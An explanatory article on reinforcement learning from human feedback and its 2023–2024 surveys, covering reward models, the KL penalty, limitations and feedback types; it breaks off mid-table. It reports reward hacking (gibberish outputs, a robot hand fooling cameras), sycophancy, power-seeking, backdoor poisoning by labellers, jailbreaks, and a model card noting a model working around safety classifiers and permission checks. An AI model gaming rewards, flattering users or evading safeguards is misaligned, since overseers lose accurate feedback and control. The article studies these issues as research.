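# Surveys of reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2023 to 2024

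## How RLHF works and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known as the final training step for language models, which are programs that continue a text piece by piece, and especially for OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022.

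Two long surveys followed a year later. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogues what can go wrong, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods. Both describe the same core procedure, which is to collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and train the system to score well on that model.

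### The three steps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Somebody has to write the rule that determines the reward. In a video game the rule can use the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, though, and RLHF relies on those judgments.

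Suppose a company is building a chatbot. It starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of web text and, usually, from thousands of answers written by people. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. When a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, the policy writes two answers. Answer A gives a time and one tip, while answer B gives the same time after three paragraphs of food history. A paid labeller reads both and picks A. This choice is called a comparison, and it is the most common form of feedback in RLHF.

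Rating answers out of ten would in principle give more information than comparing them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an early version of their work but dropped them because two good labellers would use the scale differently and scores drifted as the policy's output changed. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT reused, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The rankings covered some 33,000 prompts, and labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

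The company cannot pay people to judge every answer the policy will try during training, so it trains a stand-in. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which should be higher for answers people would rate more highly. To connect those numbers to the labellers' verdicts, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

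P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If the reward model gives A a 2 and B a 1, the exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The formula predicts that about 73 labellers in 100 would choose A. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win.

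Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual verdicts as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). Say four labellers judge the egg answers and three pick A. If the model gives each labeller a probability p of choosing A, the probability of that set of verdicts is p³(1 − p). This is 0.063 when the two rewards are equal, 0.105 when A's reward is higher by 1, and 0.041 when it is higher by 3, because so large a gap makes the one vote against A very unlikely. The best value is p = 0.75, a gap of 1.10. A real reward model cannot set each gap freely, because the same parameters score every answer in the dataset. Sharing parameters also allows it to score answers that no one has judged.

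In practice engineers minimise the negative logarithm of the same quantity, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below, so training mostly corrects the pairs that the model ranks backwards. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups and found that reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they were trained on only 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

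No human needs to read anything in the last step. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm has usually been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. Over many rounds, the chatbot's answers to the egg question become more like A and less like B. Companies often then repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers.

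### What the KL penalty prevents

The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity it maximises on average is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now writes this answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets how much the difference counts. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Hence the name KL penalty. If answer A has a reward of 2, β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write A, the penalty is 0.1 × 3.0 and the net score is 1.7.

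The penalty term is there because a reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and its scores mean little outside that range. In a controlled experiment, Ziegler and colleagues had the policy continue passages from books and used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to reward positive-sounding text. Without the penalty, the policy gave quite different passages the same continuation: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score corresponded to 99.97% positive.

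Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while failing at what its designers wanted it to measure. The problem is older than language models. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera detects no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up.

The KL penalty is large for gibberish because the starting model would almost never write it. At β = 0.1, a policy that always produces a string with a probability of one in 10²⁴ under the starting model incurs a penalty of about 5.5, which is more than the reward either egg answer could receive. But the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not whether the change is good or bad. The starting model already writes padded answers quite readily, so a policy can drift towards padding with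 little penalty if the labellers like it. Something similar seems to have happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) admitted in its launch post that the model was often too wordy, and blamed both over-optimization and trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

Choosing the strength of the KL penalty involves trade-offs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their model worse on some standard language tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing in further training on ordinary text. The penalty can also limit useful exploration. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025)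 proposed relaxing it wherever the starting model's predictions are uncertain, and this beat the standard penalty on arithmetic problems with longer numbers than the model had been trained on. That test was narrow, and the paper still described the KL penalty as the usual practice.

### From preference-based reinforcement learning to ChatGPT

Years before the term RLHF was in use, systems such as TAMER (2009) had a human trainer supply the reward signal directly, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. In 2011 two groups, one including Riad Akrour and the other Weiwei Cheng, independently proposed learning from qualitative judgements instead, such as which of two behaviours is better. This became preference-based reinforcement learning. Fürnkranz, Park and colleagues, including Cheng, built an early version in which the program simulates actions, compares their outcomes, and learns to rank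 the available actions.

Casper and colleagues instead start their history with revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that people's choices can be used to infer what they want. The two accounts are compatible, but founders of the field helped write the surveys of its methods. Akrour and Johannes Fürnkranz co-wrote the 2017 survey with Wirth, and Eyke Hüllermeier, who had worked with Cheng, co-wrote the 2023 survey with Kaufmann.

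Wirth and colleagues gave the young field a common framework. They argued for learning from comparisons because rewards are hard to write by hand, and reward hacking was only one of the problems they saw. In a cancer treatment problem, for example, a patient's death should count as infinitely bad, but standard algorithms cannot handle an infinite penalty, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. Wirth and colleagues sorted existing algorithms by what each one learns from the comparisons. Some learn a policy directly, some learn a model that predicts which of two options the expert prefers, and some learn a utility function that gives each option a number. The reward model used to train a chatbot is a utility function of this kind.

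Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, had meanwhile scaled that last approach up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. With 700 such choices per task, simulated robots came close to the performance they reached with the true reward on eight benchmark tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human choices per game, the program learned substantially on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. Most strikingly, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which no one had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. Christiano and colleagues wrote in the published abstract that about 0.1% of the program's experience needed human feedback.

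"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used the Bradley-Terry formula, which implies that people almost never err when one option is much better. Tired contractors do err in such cases, so the team assumed that 10% of responses were random. The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and in Pong the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The team concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy changes.

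Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model. When the task was to continue a story in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model to the original 86% of the time. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and labellers preferred the results even to summaries that people had written. The team suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the policy had learned to pass that test, and no KL penalty would have detected the problem.

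The technique is older than the name "RLHF", which Kaufmann and colleagues trace to papers from 2021 and 2022. At first it was another label for learning from comparisons. Askell, Bai and colleagues used the term in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021) and credited the technique to Christiano and colleagues. The term now also covers learning from corrections, written comments and other kinds of feedback.

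InstructGPT followed in March 2022 and showed the commercial value of RLHF. Labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and at equal size they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. It also made up facts about half as often on tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text (21% against 41%), though it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT with different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies. In February 2025, *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* still described RLHF on pairwise comparisons as the way most alignment procedures worked.

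### Assumptions inherited from older fields

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace a much longer history in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They argue that RLHF borrowed ideas from fields where certain conditions held, without checking whether those conditions still held.

This history begins in 1662 with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook that taught readers to weigh how good or bad an outcome is together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later proposed that everything in life could be measured on one scale, and Frank Ramsey made the idea quantitative in 1931. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single numerical utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet certain consistency conditions. The word "reward" came from experiments on animal learning. The mathematics of maximising reward over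 time came from control engineering, through Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. Problems in that field usually had a definite measure of success, such as using the least energy.

Together, these supply what Lambert and colleagues call the assumptions of RLHF: that preferences exist, that numbers can capture all of them, that a higher score means better behaviour, and that a best solution exists. The researchers also list "presumptions", habits of practice with less theory behind them, including that pairwise comparisons are an adequate basis for human values and that a single model can represent many people.

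Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns one person with consistent preferences, but a reward model pools the judgments of dozens of labellers as if they were one person. Suppose half the labellers firmly prefer the shorter of two answers and half firmly prefer the longer. The best-fitting difference in reward between the answers is zero, just as it would be if every labeller were indifferent, so the disagreement is lost from the training signal. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a related limit, describing their procedure as fitting the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values in general.

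The gibberish from Ziegler's experiment shows that a higher score does not always mean better behaviour, and practitioners acknowledge this whenever they add a KL penalty. Lambert and colleagues offer a history and a list of questions to investigate, but no measurements of their own, so they shed little light on how much any of this matters in a working chatbot.

By the middle of 2023, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, but companies rarely released their reward models, which made measurement difficult for outsiders. Casper and colleagues observed that research and product teams already knew about many of the method's shortcomings but that little public work had set them out systematically, so they wrote their survey to do that. Kaufmann and colleagues saw a gap in the surveys of methods. The last comparable one, by Wirth and colleagues,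 had appeared almost two years before the GPT-2 experiments and dealt mainly with algorithms that learn a policy without a reward model.

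## July 2023: a catalogue of RLHF's limitations

Casper and 31 colleagues, mostly at universities, reviewed more than 250 papers for the survey, which they released in July 2023 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that December. Several of the group had spent years training robots with human feedback, and one, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, also co-wrote the history of the assumptions RLHF inherited. The survey contains no new experiments. It lists 23 problems and sorts them in two ways.

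The catalogue classifies problems in two ways. The first is by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the reward model and policy. The second is by what it would take to solve them. A problem is "tractable" if better methods could address it within RLHF, and "fundamental" if fully solving it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Better practice can still reduce a fundamental problem, but developers then have to address what remains with other safety measures, or not use RLHF.

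| Stage | Tractable (13) | Fundamental (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative labellers; biased labellers; deliberate sabotage; careless mistakes; labellers who see too little; skewed choice of examples | Tasks too hard to judge; people can be misled; good data costs more; richer feedback takes more effort |
| Reward model | Hard to evaluate | One person's values do not fit a reward function; nor do a whole society's; wrong generalisation; reward hacking |
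| Policy | Unstable training; vulnerability to attack; biases from the starting model; loss of variety | Wrong generalisation; power-seeking |
| Joint training | Shifting data; timing of fresh feedback | None |

Eight of the ten fundamental problems lie in the feedback or the reward model, so a perfect reinforcement learning algorithm would not solve most of them.

### What labellers miss

Human judgement sometimes fails because companies pay labellers per example, which often encourages them to rush, or because labellers hand the work to a chatbot. A malicious labeller could also plant a hidden trigger in the model by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. In 2023 nobody knew how feasible this was in RLHF, though a similar attack had worked on models that learn from example answers. Casper and colleagues class all of these problems as tractable, since companies can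 select, train and check their labellers better.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" also classes a case from Krakovna and colleagues as tractable. A robot hand was supposed to grasp an object in a three-dimensional scene, but the people judging its attempts saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The remedy is to show people everything the policy can observe, and here a second camera angle would probably have been enough.

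More information does not always help people judge a model's output. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people checked summaries from a language model and missed more than half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time. Perry and colleagues found that people overlooked security holes that AI coding assistants had introduced. Casper and colleagues consider this limitation fundamental and expect it to be worst with systems that outperform humans, because researchers will struggle to model how people misjudge such systems and so cannot correct for it. The summary experiment is good evidence that attentive readers miss serious errors. It does not measure how often people choose the worse of two summaries, since someone who misses an error may still pick the better one for other reasons.

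Random mistakes would partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that a policy can provoke are more dangerous. Training pushes the policy towards whatever people approve of, so any reliable way of fooling labellers earns reward. For instance, if labellers tend to believe confident answers, the policy gains by sounding confident whether or not it is right. It may also gain from sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful.

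The argument here was stronger than the evidence available in 2023. Casper and colleagues cited language models that imitated human persuasion, press reports of Microsoft's Bing chatbot manipulating its users, and tests in which sycophancy grew with model size. But models show some sycophancy before RLHF, and the survey leaves open how much of it RLHF causes.

### What a comparison leaves out

Comparisons are easy to collect partly because they leave out how much better one answer is than the other. Casper and colleagues show the drawback with a small example. Labellers always value an option of type A at 1. They value an option of type B at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its merit, and at 0 in the rest. B's average value is 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times A's. Yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, because labellers prefer it whenever they overlook B's merit.

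Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% win rate for A corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in A's favour. Raising B's value from 10 to 1,000 would not change the gap, because labellers report only which option is better.

Optimisation then turns a modest preference into a near-certainty. In theory, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58. If the starting model wrote the two equally often, the optimal policy would write A about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction.

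Numerical ratings would put B first if people could give them consistently, but people find that hard. As a compromise, Wilde and colleagues had people move a slider to show how strongly they preferred one option, but this needed a more complicated model of each person's behaviour. Corrections take more work and depend on the skill of the person making them. Written comments carry the most information, but converting them into a reward is difficult, and by mid-2023 no one had done it for language models. The survey therefore treats the trade-off between how much information feedback carries and how easy it is to collect and use as fundamental.

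The same arithmetic applies when labellers' tastes differ. If 40% of them prefer B, their preference almost disappears from the output.

Who the labellers are matters too. About half of OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. At Anthropic, 68% of the evaluators hired were white. OpenAI also selected people partly for agreement with its own researchers. Studies had found that OpenAI's models became more politically biased after RLHF, and Casper and colleagues suspect that this selection contributed but say the cause is unclear. They class recruitment as a tractable problem and the use of one reward function as a fundamental one. That seems right, because a single reward function gives each answer only one score, even if the labellers are representative.

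Fitting several reward functions instead is difficult. Zhao and colleagues proved that developers cannot identify a mixture of reward functions from comparisons alone. Developers can model each labeller separately or tune a system to each user, but neither approach determines what a shared system should do when groups want incompatible things. Casper and colleagues point out that democracies have the same problem. Elections do not satisfy everyone, but people tend to accept them more readily than the alternatives, so the survey recommends asking whether people could accept RLHF's way of combining preferences.

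### Errors that good labels do not prevent

Even if the labellers were careful, honest and unanimous, the reward model could still learn the wrong reward function, because many different functions fit the same comparisons. In the example of the boiled egg, the preferred answer was both shorter and free of irrelevant history. If those two features go together throughout the data, a reward model that only counts words will fit the data as well as one that detects padding, and the two will differ only when a question needs a long answer. Skalse and colleagues found that this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. McKinney and colleagues found that learned reward models sometimes fail when researchers use them to train a new agent from scratch, which suggests that those models were accurate only near the behaviour of the original policy.

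Training then pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. The survey cites both theory and examples of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that reward hacking should be expected under mild conditions, and Skalse and colleagues showed that imperfect rewards that cannot be hacked are very rare in complex environments. Neither result shows how much damage reward hacking does in a chatbot with a KL penalty. An experimental result is more worrying in practice. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards across a set of test environments. If that holds generally, a reward model that was good enough for one policy may not be good enough for a more capable successor.

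Regularly collecting new comparisons helps, although doing so too often wastes labels, and Casper and colleagues list the timing as a tractable problem. But when labellers judge the policy's own output, answers that the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, and answers that it underrates disappear. Eventually labellers may never see the alternative that would have exposed the reward model's mistake.

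Reward models are hard to evaluate for a related reason. Developers usually train a policy on the reward model and ask people whether they like the results. These people have the same weaknesses as those who supplied the training data, so they are likely to miss the same errors.

A policy can also go wrong when every reward was correct, because it may have learned to pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal during training, such as the mechanism that delivers the reward. The survey's last fundamental problem is that optimal reinforcement learning agents tend to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Of the ten, this problem has the weakest support as a claim about language models. The theorems behind it concern optimal agents, which chatbots are not, and the main example is a hypothetical question-answering model that steers people away from difficult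 topics so that it gets easier questions.

RLHF also narrows the range of a model's outputs, which researchers call mode collapse. The evidence for this problem is stronger, but its meaning is more ambiguous. OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers were correct. Narrowing can be desirable, though. A model that is 90% sure the answer is yes should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in nine conversations and "no" in the tenth. Narrowing does harm when a request calls for a range of outputs, such as generating characters with a balance of genders.

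### How firm the two-way division is

Casper and colleagues call the division between tractable and fundamental problems soft. In an appendix, they explain why they classified each problem as they did and describe five problems as marginal cases. The five are two tractable problems (careless mistakes and vulnerability to attack) and three fundamental ones (representing one person's values, wrong generalisation by the reward model, and wrong generalisation by the policy).

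Vulnerability to attack is the oddest of the problems listed as tractable. Users had found many "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and even superhuman game-playing programs had lost badly to opponents built to exploit them. According to the appendix, guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks had so far proved intractable, but the problem is still listed as tractable because better training techniques might address it. "Tractable" therefore means that RLHF itself is not the obstacle, even if the problem is hard and far from solved.

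Another weakness of the catalogue is that it gives no single answer on whether sycophancy can be fixed. It lists sycophancy under biased labellers, which is a tractable problem, and also under misled labellers and power-seeking, which are both fundamental. Each placement could be defended, since better recruitment might reduce flattery without removing the incentive for it. The robot hand example raises a similar difficulty. Showing labellers everything solves the problem only if they can take it in, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that labellers with limited time and attention can miss information as easily as those given a bad camera angle.

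The fundamental problems may not be specific to RLHF. The appendix describes the single reward function as a limitation of AI alignment in general, because any method must decide what to do when people disagree. Good data also costs more than bad data for any method. The survey gives the two problems that arise from joint training as its example of ones fairly specific to RLHF, and both are tractable. So the label "fundamental" is a reason not to rely on RLHF alone, but little reason to think another method would do better.

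Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, had defended RLHF in January 2023. He had expected its main difficulties from the start: people would struggle to evaluate the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in its subtler failures. He argued that getting the basic method to work first made it possible to study those failures. It also supplied parts for more ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems.

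Critics had two main objections to RLHF. The first was that it hides problems by producing models whose bad behaviour looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use weak judges and have stronger ones check the results. The second was that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. He thought this effect was small, because training on good example answers worked nearly as well. One critic answered that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both were estimating RLHF's contribution without having measured it.

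Casper and colleagues quote Christiano's description of RLHF as a "basic solution" without disputing it. Much of the remaining difference between their view and his depends on what counts as RLHF. Casper and colleagues call the difficulty of judging hard tasks fundamental because solving it would mean no longer using human feedback the way RLHF does. Christiano expected many of the solutions to keep the same basic structure, with AI assisting the human judges. If a labeller with an AI assistant is still doing RLHF, the problem starts to look tractable. The survey discusses such assistance, with reservations. In three experiments, people disagreed with AI-generated feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases, and someone still has to make sure the assistant is trustworthy.

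### Layers of protection and a disclosure list

Since RLHF cannot be sufficient on its own, Casper and colleagues recommend combining several safety measures with different weaknesses. They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but a stack can have none that go all the way through. Their candidates include training on inputs designed to cause failures, outside audits, and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. The benefit depends on the measures failing in different cases. Three checks that each miss one dangerous output in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their errors were independent, but could miss as many as one in ten if they all depended on the same human judgement. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be hard to achieve, because so many of RLHF's problems also occur in other methods.

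Outsiders cannot tell where the holes are unless companies describe their training. The survey lists 11 items that developers of high-stakes systems should disclose to the public or to auditors. Five concern the data and the feedback:

- what went into pretraining
- how the company selected and trained its evaluators
- how it chose the examples they judged
- what type of feedback they gave
- how it checked quality and agreement

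Two items are the reward model's loss function, including how it treats disagreement, and the results of testing the reward model. Another is an evaluation of the policy that covers risky capabilities such as deception. The last three are audits, expected risks, and plans for monitoring and correcting failures after release. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI similar questions, but only after problems with ChatGPT had come to light.

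Three years later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers the later items on the list in detail. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Most of this one's more than 200 pages are about the behaviour and abilities of the finished model. Anthropic describes outside testing and internal monitoring, and reports some unflattering results, including that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and that in rare cases it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks.

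The account of human feedback is much less detailed. In one paragraph on crowd workers, Anthropic says it finds them through data work platforms and uses them for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also commits to fair pay and wellness standards. This addresses another concern in the survey, which noted that OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for distressing work. The paragraph does not cover how the workers are selected or trained, or how often they agree with each other. Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material, and the table of contents has no section on a reward model.

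Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training section of the card for the next models, which came out in November. Auditors may know more than the public, and Casper and colleagues accept private disclosure where publication would help others copy dangerous capabilities. That reason hardly applies to the make-up of a labelling workforce, which Anthropic published in 2022.

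## December 2023 to 2025: surveys of RLHF methods

Kaufmann and colleagues first released their survey in December 2023. It covers how developers choose which outputs to show people and the mathematical theory of learning from people's answers, neither of which Casper and colleagues covered. Kaufmann and colleagues call their survey the "canonical continuation" of the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, which covered only feedback given as comparisons. By 2023, many researchers had begun to use other kinds of feedback.

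The new survey covers methods that learn a reward model interactively and take their objective only from human feedback. This excludes systems in which a person gives hints to a program that already has a reward function. It also excludes learning only from a fixed set of expert demonstrations, although many projects start with demonstrations and then refine the result with comparisons.

Most of the survey's examples come from robotics and simulated control, where many of the techniques originated. Kaufmann and colleagues kept that emphasis through several revisions. They revised the text in April 2024, published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* on 27 July 2025, and updated the preprint that December. The journal gave the survey a "Survey Certification", a distinction for unusually thorough surveys. According to the published abstract, the survey has a new section on language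 models, but its coverage is still most comprehensive for control and robotics. It is therefore an indirect way to learn how companies train chatbots, though it covers many kinds of feedback that robotics researchers have tried and chatbot developers rarely use.

### Eleven kinds of feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues use six attributes, adapted from earlier work by Metz and colleagues, to describe how types of human feedback differ. For example, a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of water across a desk could pick the better of two attempts (a comparison), supply a better path after an attempt (a correction), or press the stop button as the cup nears a laptop (an emergency stop).

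| Attribute | Comparison | Correction | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arity: how many attempts the person judges together | Two or more | One | One |
| Involvement: the person's part in producing the behaviour | Watches | Watches, then helps produce a better version | Watches |
| Granularity: how much behaviour the feedback covers | Usually a short segment | A whole attempt | A whole attempt |
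| Abstraction: raw behaviour or selected features of it | Usually raw behaviour | Raw behaviour | Raw behaviour |
| Explicitness: whether the person means to give feedback | Explicit | Usually explicit | Implicit |
| Intent: what the person is trying to do | Evaluate | Usually instruct | Protect the laptop |

Comparisons require the least from the person, who need not know how to do the task, but each one gives little information. A correction gives more, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Jain and colleagues treated the corrected path as a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating the correction as a comparison in which the person preferred the corrected path to the original, but they did not test the idea.

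An emergency stop shows that something was going wrong but not what the robot should have done instead. Stops are also rare, so the survey classes them as a supplement to other feedback. The Bradley-Terry formula can still handle them. Jeon and colleagues treat a stop as a choice between letting the attempt continue and having the robot stand still from that moment. If continuing would earn −2 and standing still would earn 0, the person should press the button with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. By the same logic, not pressing it counts as mild approval.

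Jeon and colleagues extended this reading to almost every kind of feedback by treating feedback as a choice from a set of options, where people are more likely to pick options with higher rewards. This can fail when the algorithm is wrong about which options the person considered. If the person had not noticed the stop button, for example, the algorithm would wrongly interpret their failure to press it as approval. Freedman and colleagues studied errors of this sort and found that the damage ranged from none to drastic, depending on which options the algorithm had wrongly included or left out.

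Five more of the eleven classes can train a reward model without other feedback. People can call a single attempt good or bad, mark where an attempt got better or worse, suggest a rough reward function, comment in words, or react with facial expressions and gestures. The remaining three support other feedback. People can point out which parts of a scene matter, demonstrate a feature such as distance from the laptop, or say which two of three attempts are most alike.

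### Choosing which comparisons to request

Labels are expensive, so it makes sense to collect them for the pairs that will improve the system most. An acquisition function is the rule that ranks the candidate pairs. Nearly all the acquisition functions in the survey measure uncertainty, which can be of two kinds. More labels reduce uncertainty about what people want, but not the unpredictability of their answers, which would remain even if the system had learned their preferences exactly.

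One popular rule does not distinguish between the two. Under this rule, several reward models are trained on the same labels, and the pair of behaviors chosen for comparison is the one for which their predictions are, on average, closest to a coin flip. Suppose there are two reward models and two candidate questions. The first question compares two nearly identical walks by a simulated robot, and both models predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer the left-hand walk. The second compares a crawl with a hop, and one model gives the crawl a 95% chance of being preferred while the other gives it 5%.

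Entropy measures unpredictability, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's prediction for the two walks also has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction for the crawl and the hop has only 0.29 bits. Choosing the pair with the highest average entropy therefore selects the walks. The person then has to compare clips that both models score equally, and neither answer would be evidence for one model over the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons between options of similar value are always the noisiest, and they are also the hardest for people to judge.

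A better rule is to choose questions on which the models disagree. Information gain measures this disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For the two walks it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the crawl and the hop the averaged prediction is 50%, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Bıyık and colleagues showed that this rule also tends to choose questions that people find easier.

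The experimental results are less clear-cut than the theory. Average entropy often beats random selection in benchmark comparisons, despite the flaw. However, those benchmarks, by Lee and colleagues, used simulated labellers, which do not tire of judging near-ties. Random selection has also performed surprisingly well in some experiments, including Christiano and colleagues' work on robots and Atari games. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question which rule suits which task.

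Other considerations besides uncertainty affect which question to ask. A label is wasted if it improves the reward model's predictions for situations the policy will never reach, or if the question repeats the previous one in another form. Early in training, both clips may be so bad that a preference between them means little. If a person is waiting, a decent question now can be more useful than the ideal question a minute later.

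### How far to trust an answer

The basic Bradley-Terry formula treats all labellers as equally reliable. Many researchers add a rationality coefficient, β, which has nothing to do with the β that weights the KL penalty:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(r_B − r_A)))

If the reward gap is 1 in A's favour, a labeller with β = 3 picks A 95% of the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. A labeller with β = 0 is equally likely to pick either. When two labellers disagree about a pair, the best estimate of the gap is zero if they are equally reliable, but about 1.1 in A's favour if the one who chose A has β = 3 and the other has β = 0.2.

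β is hard to estimate because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward gap, so a careful labeller judging a small difference looks the same as a careless one judging a large difference. A β of 2 with a gap of 1 and a β of 1 with a gap of 2 both predict an 88% chance of choosing the higher-reward option. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β using calibration questions for which they already knew the rewards, and this improved what the system learned. Most real tasks have no such questions, and a person's reliability can also change with fatigue.

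Some labeller error is useful because the rate at which people pick the worse of two options shows how close in quality they think the two are. A labeller who never erred would reveal only the order of the options.

Developers check labellers by measuring how often they agree with each other and with the researchers. The survey gives rates from three OpenAI projects: the GPT-2 work by Ziegler and colleagues, a 2020 study of summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues, and InstructGPT. The raw percentages are hard to compare because Ziegler's labellers chose among four texts, where guessing gives 25% agreement, while Stiennon's chose between two, where it gives 50%. The last column below rescales each rate so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several answers at a time, so their rescaled figure assumes that the rate refers to pairs taken from those rankings.

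| Task | Who agreed | Rate | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: best of four continuations or summaries | Researchers with each other | 60% | 0.47 |
| Same | Researchers with labellers | 38% or 46%, depending on the task | 0.17 or 0.28 |
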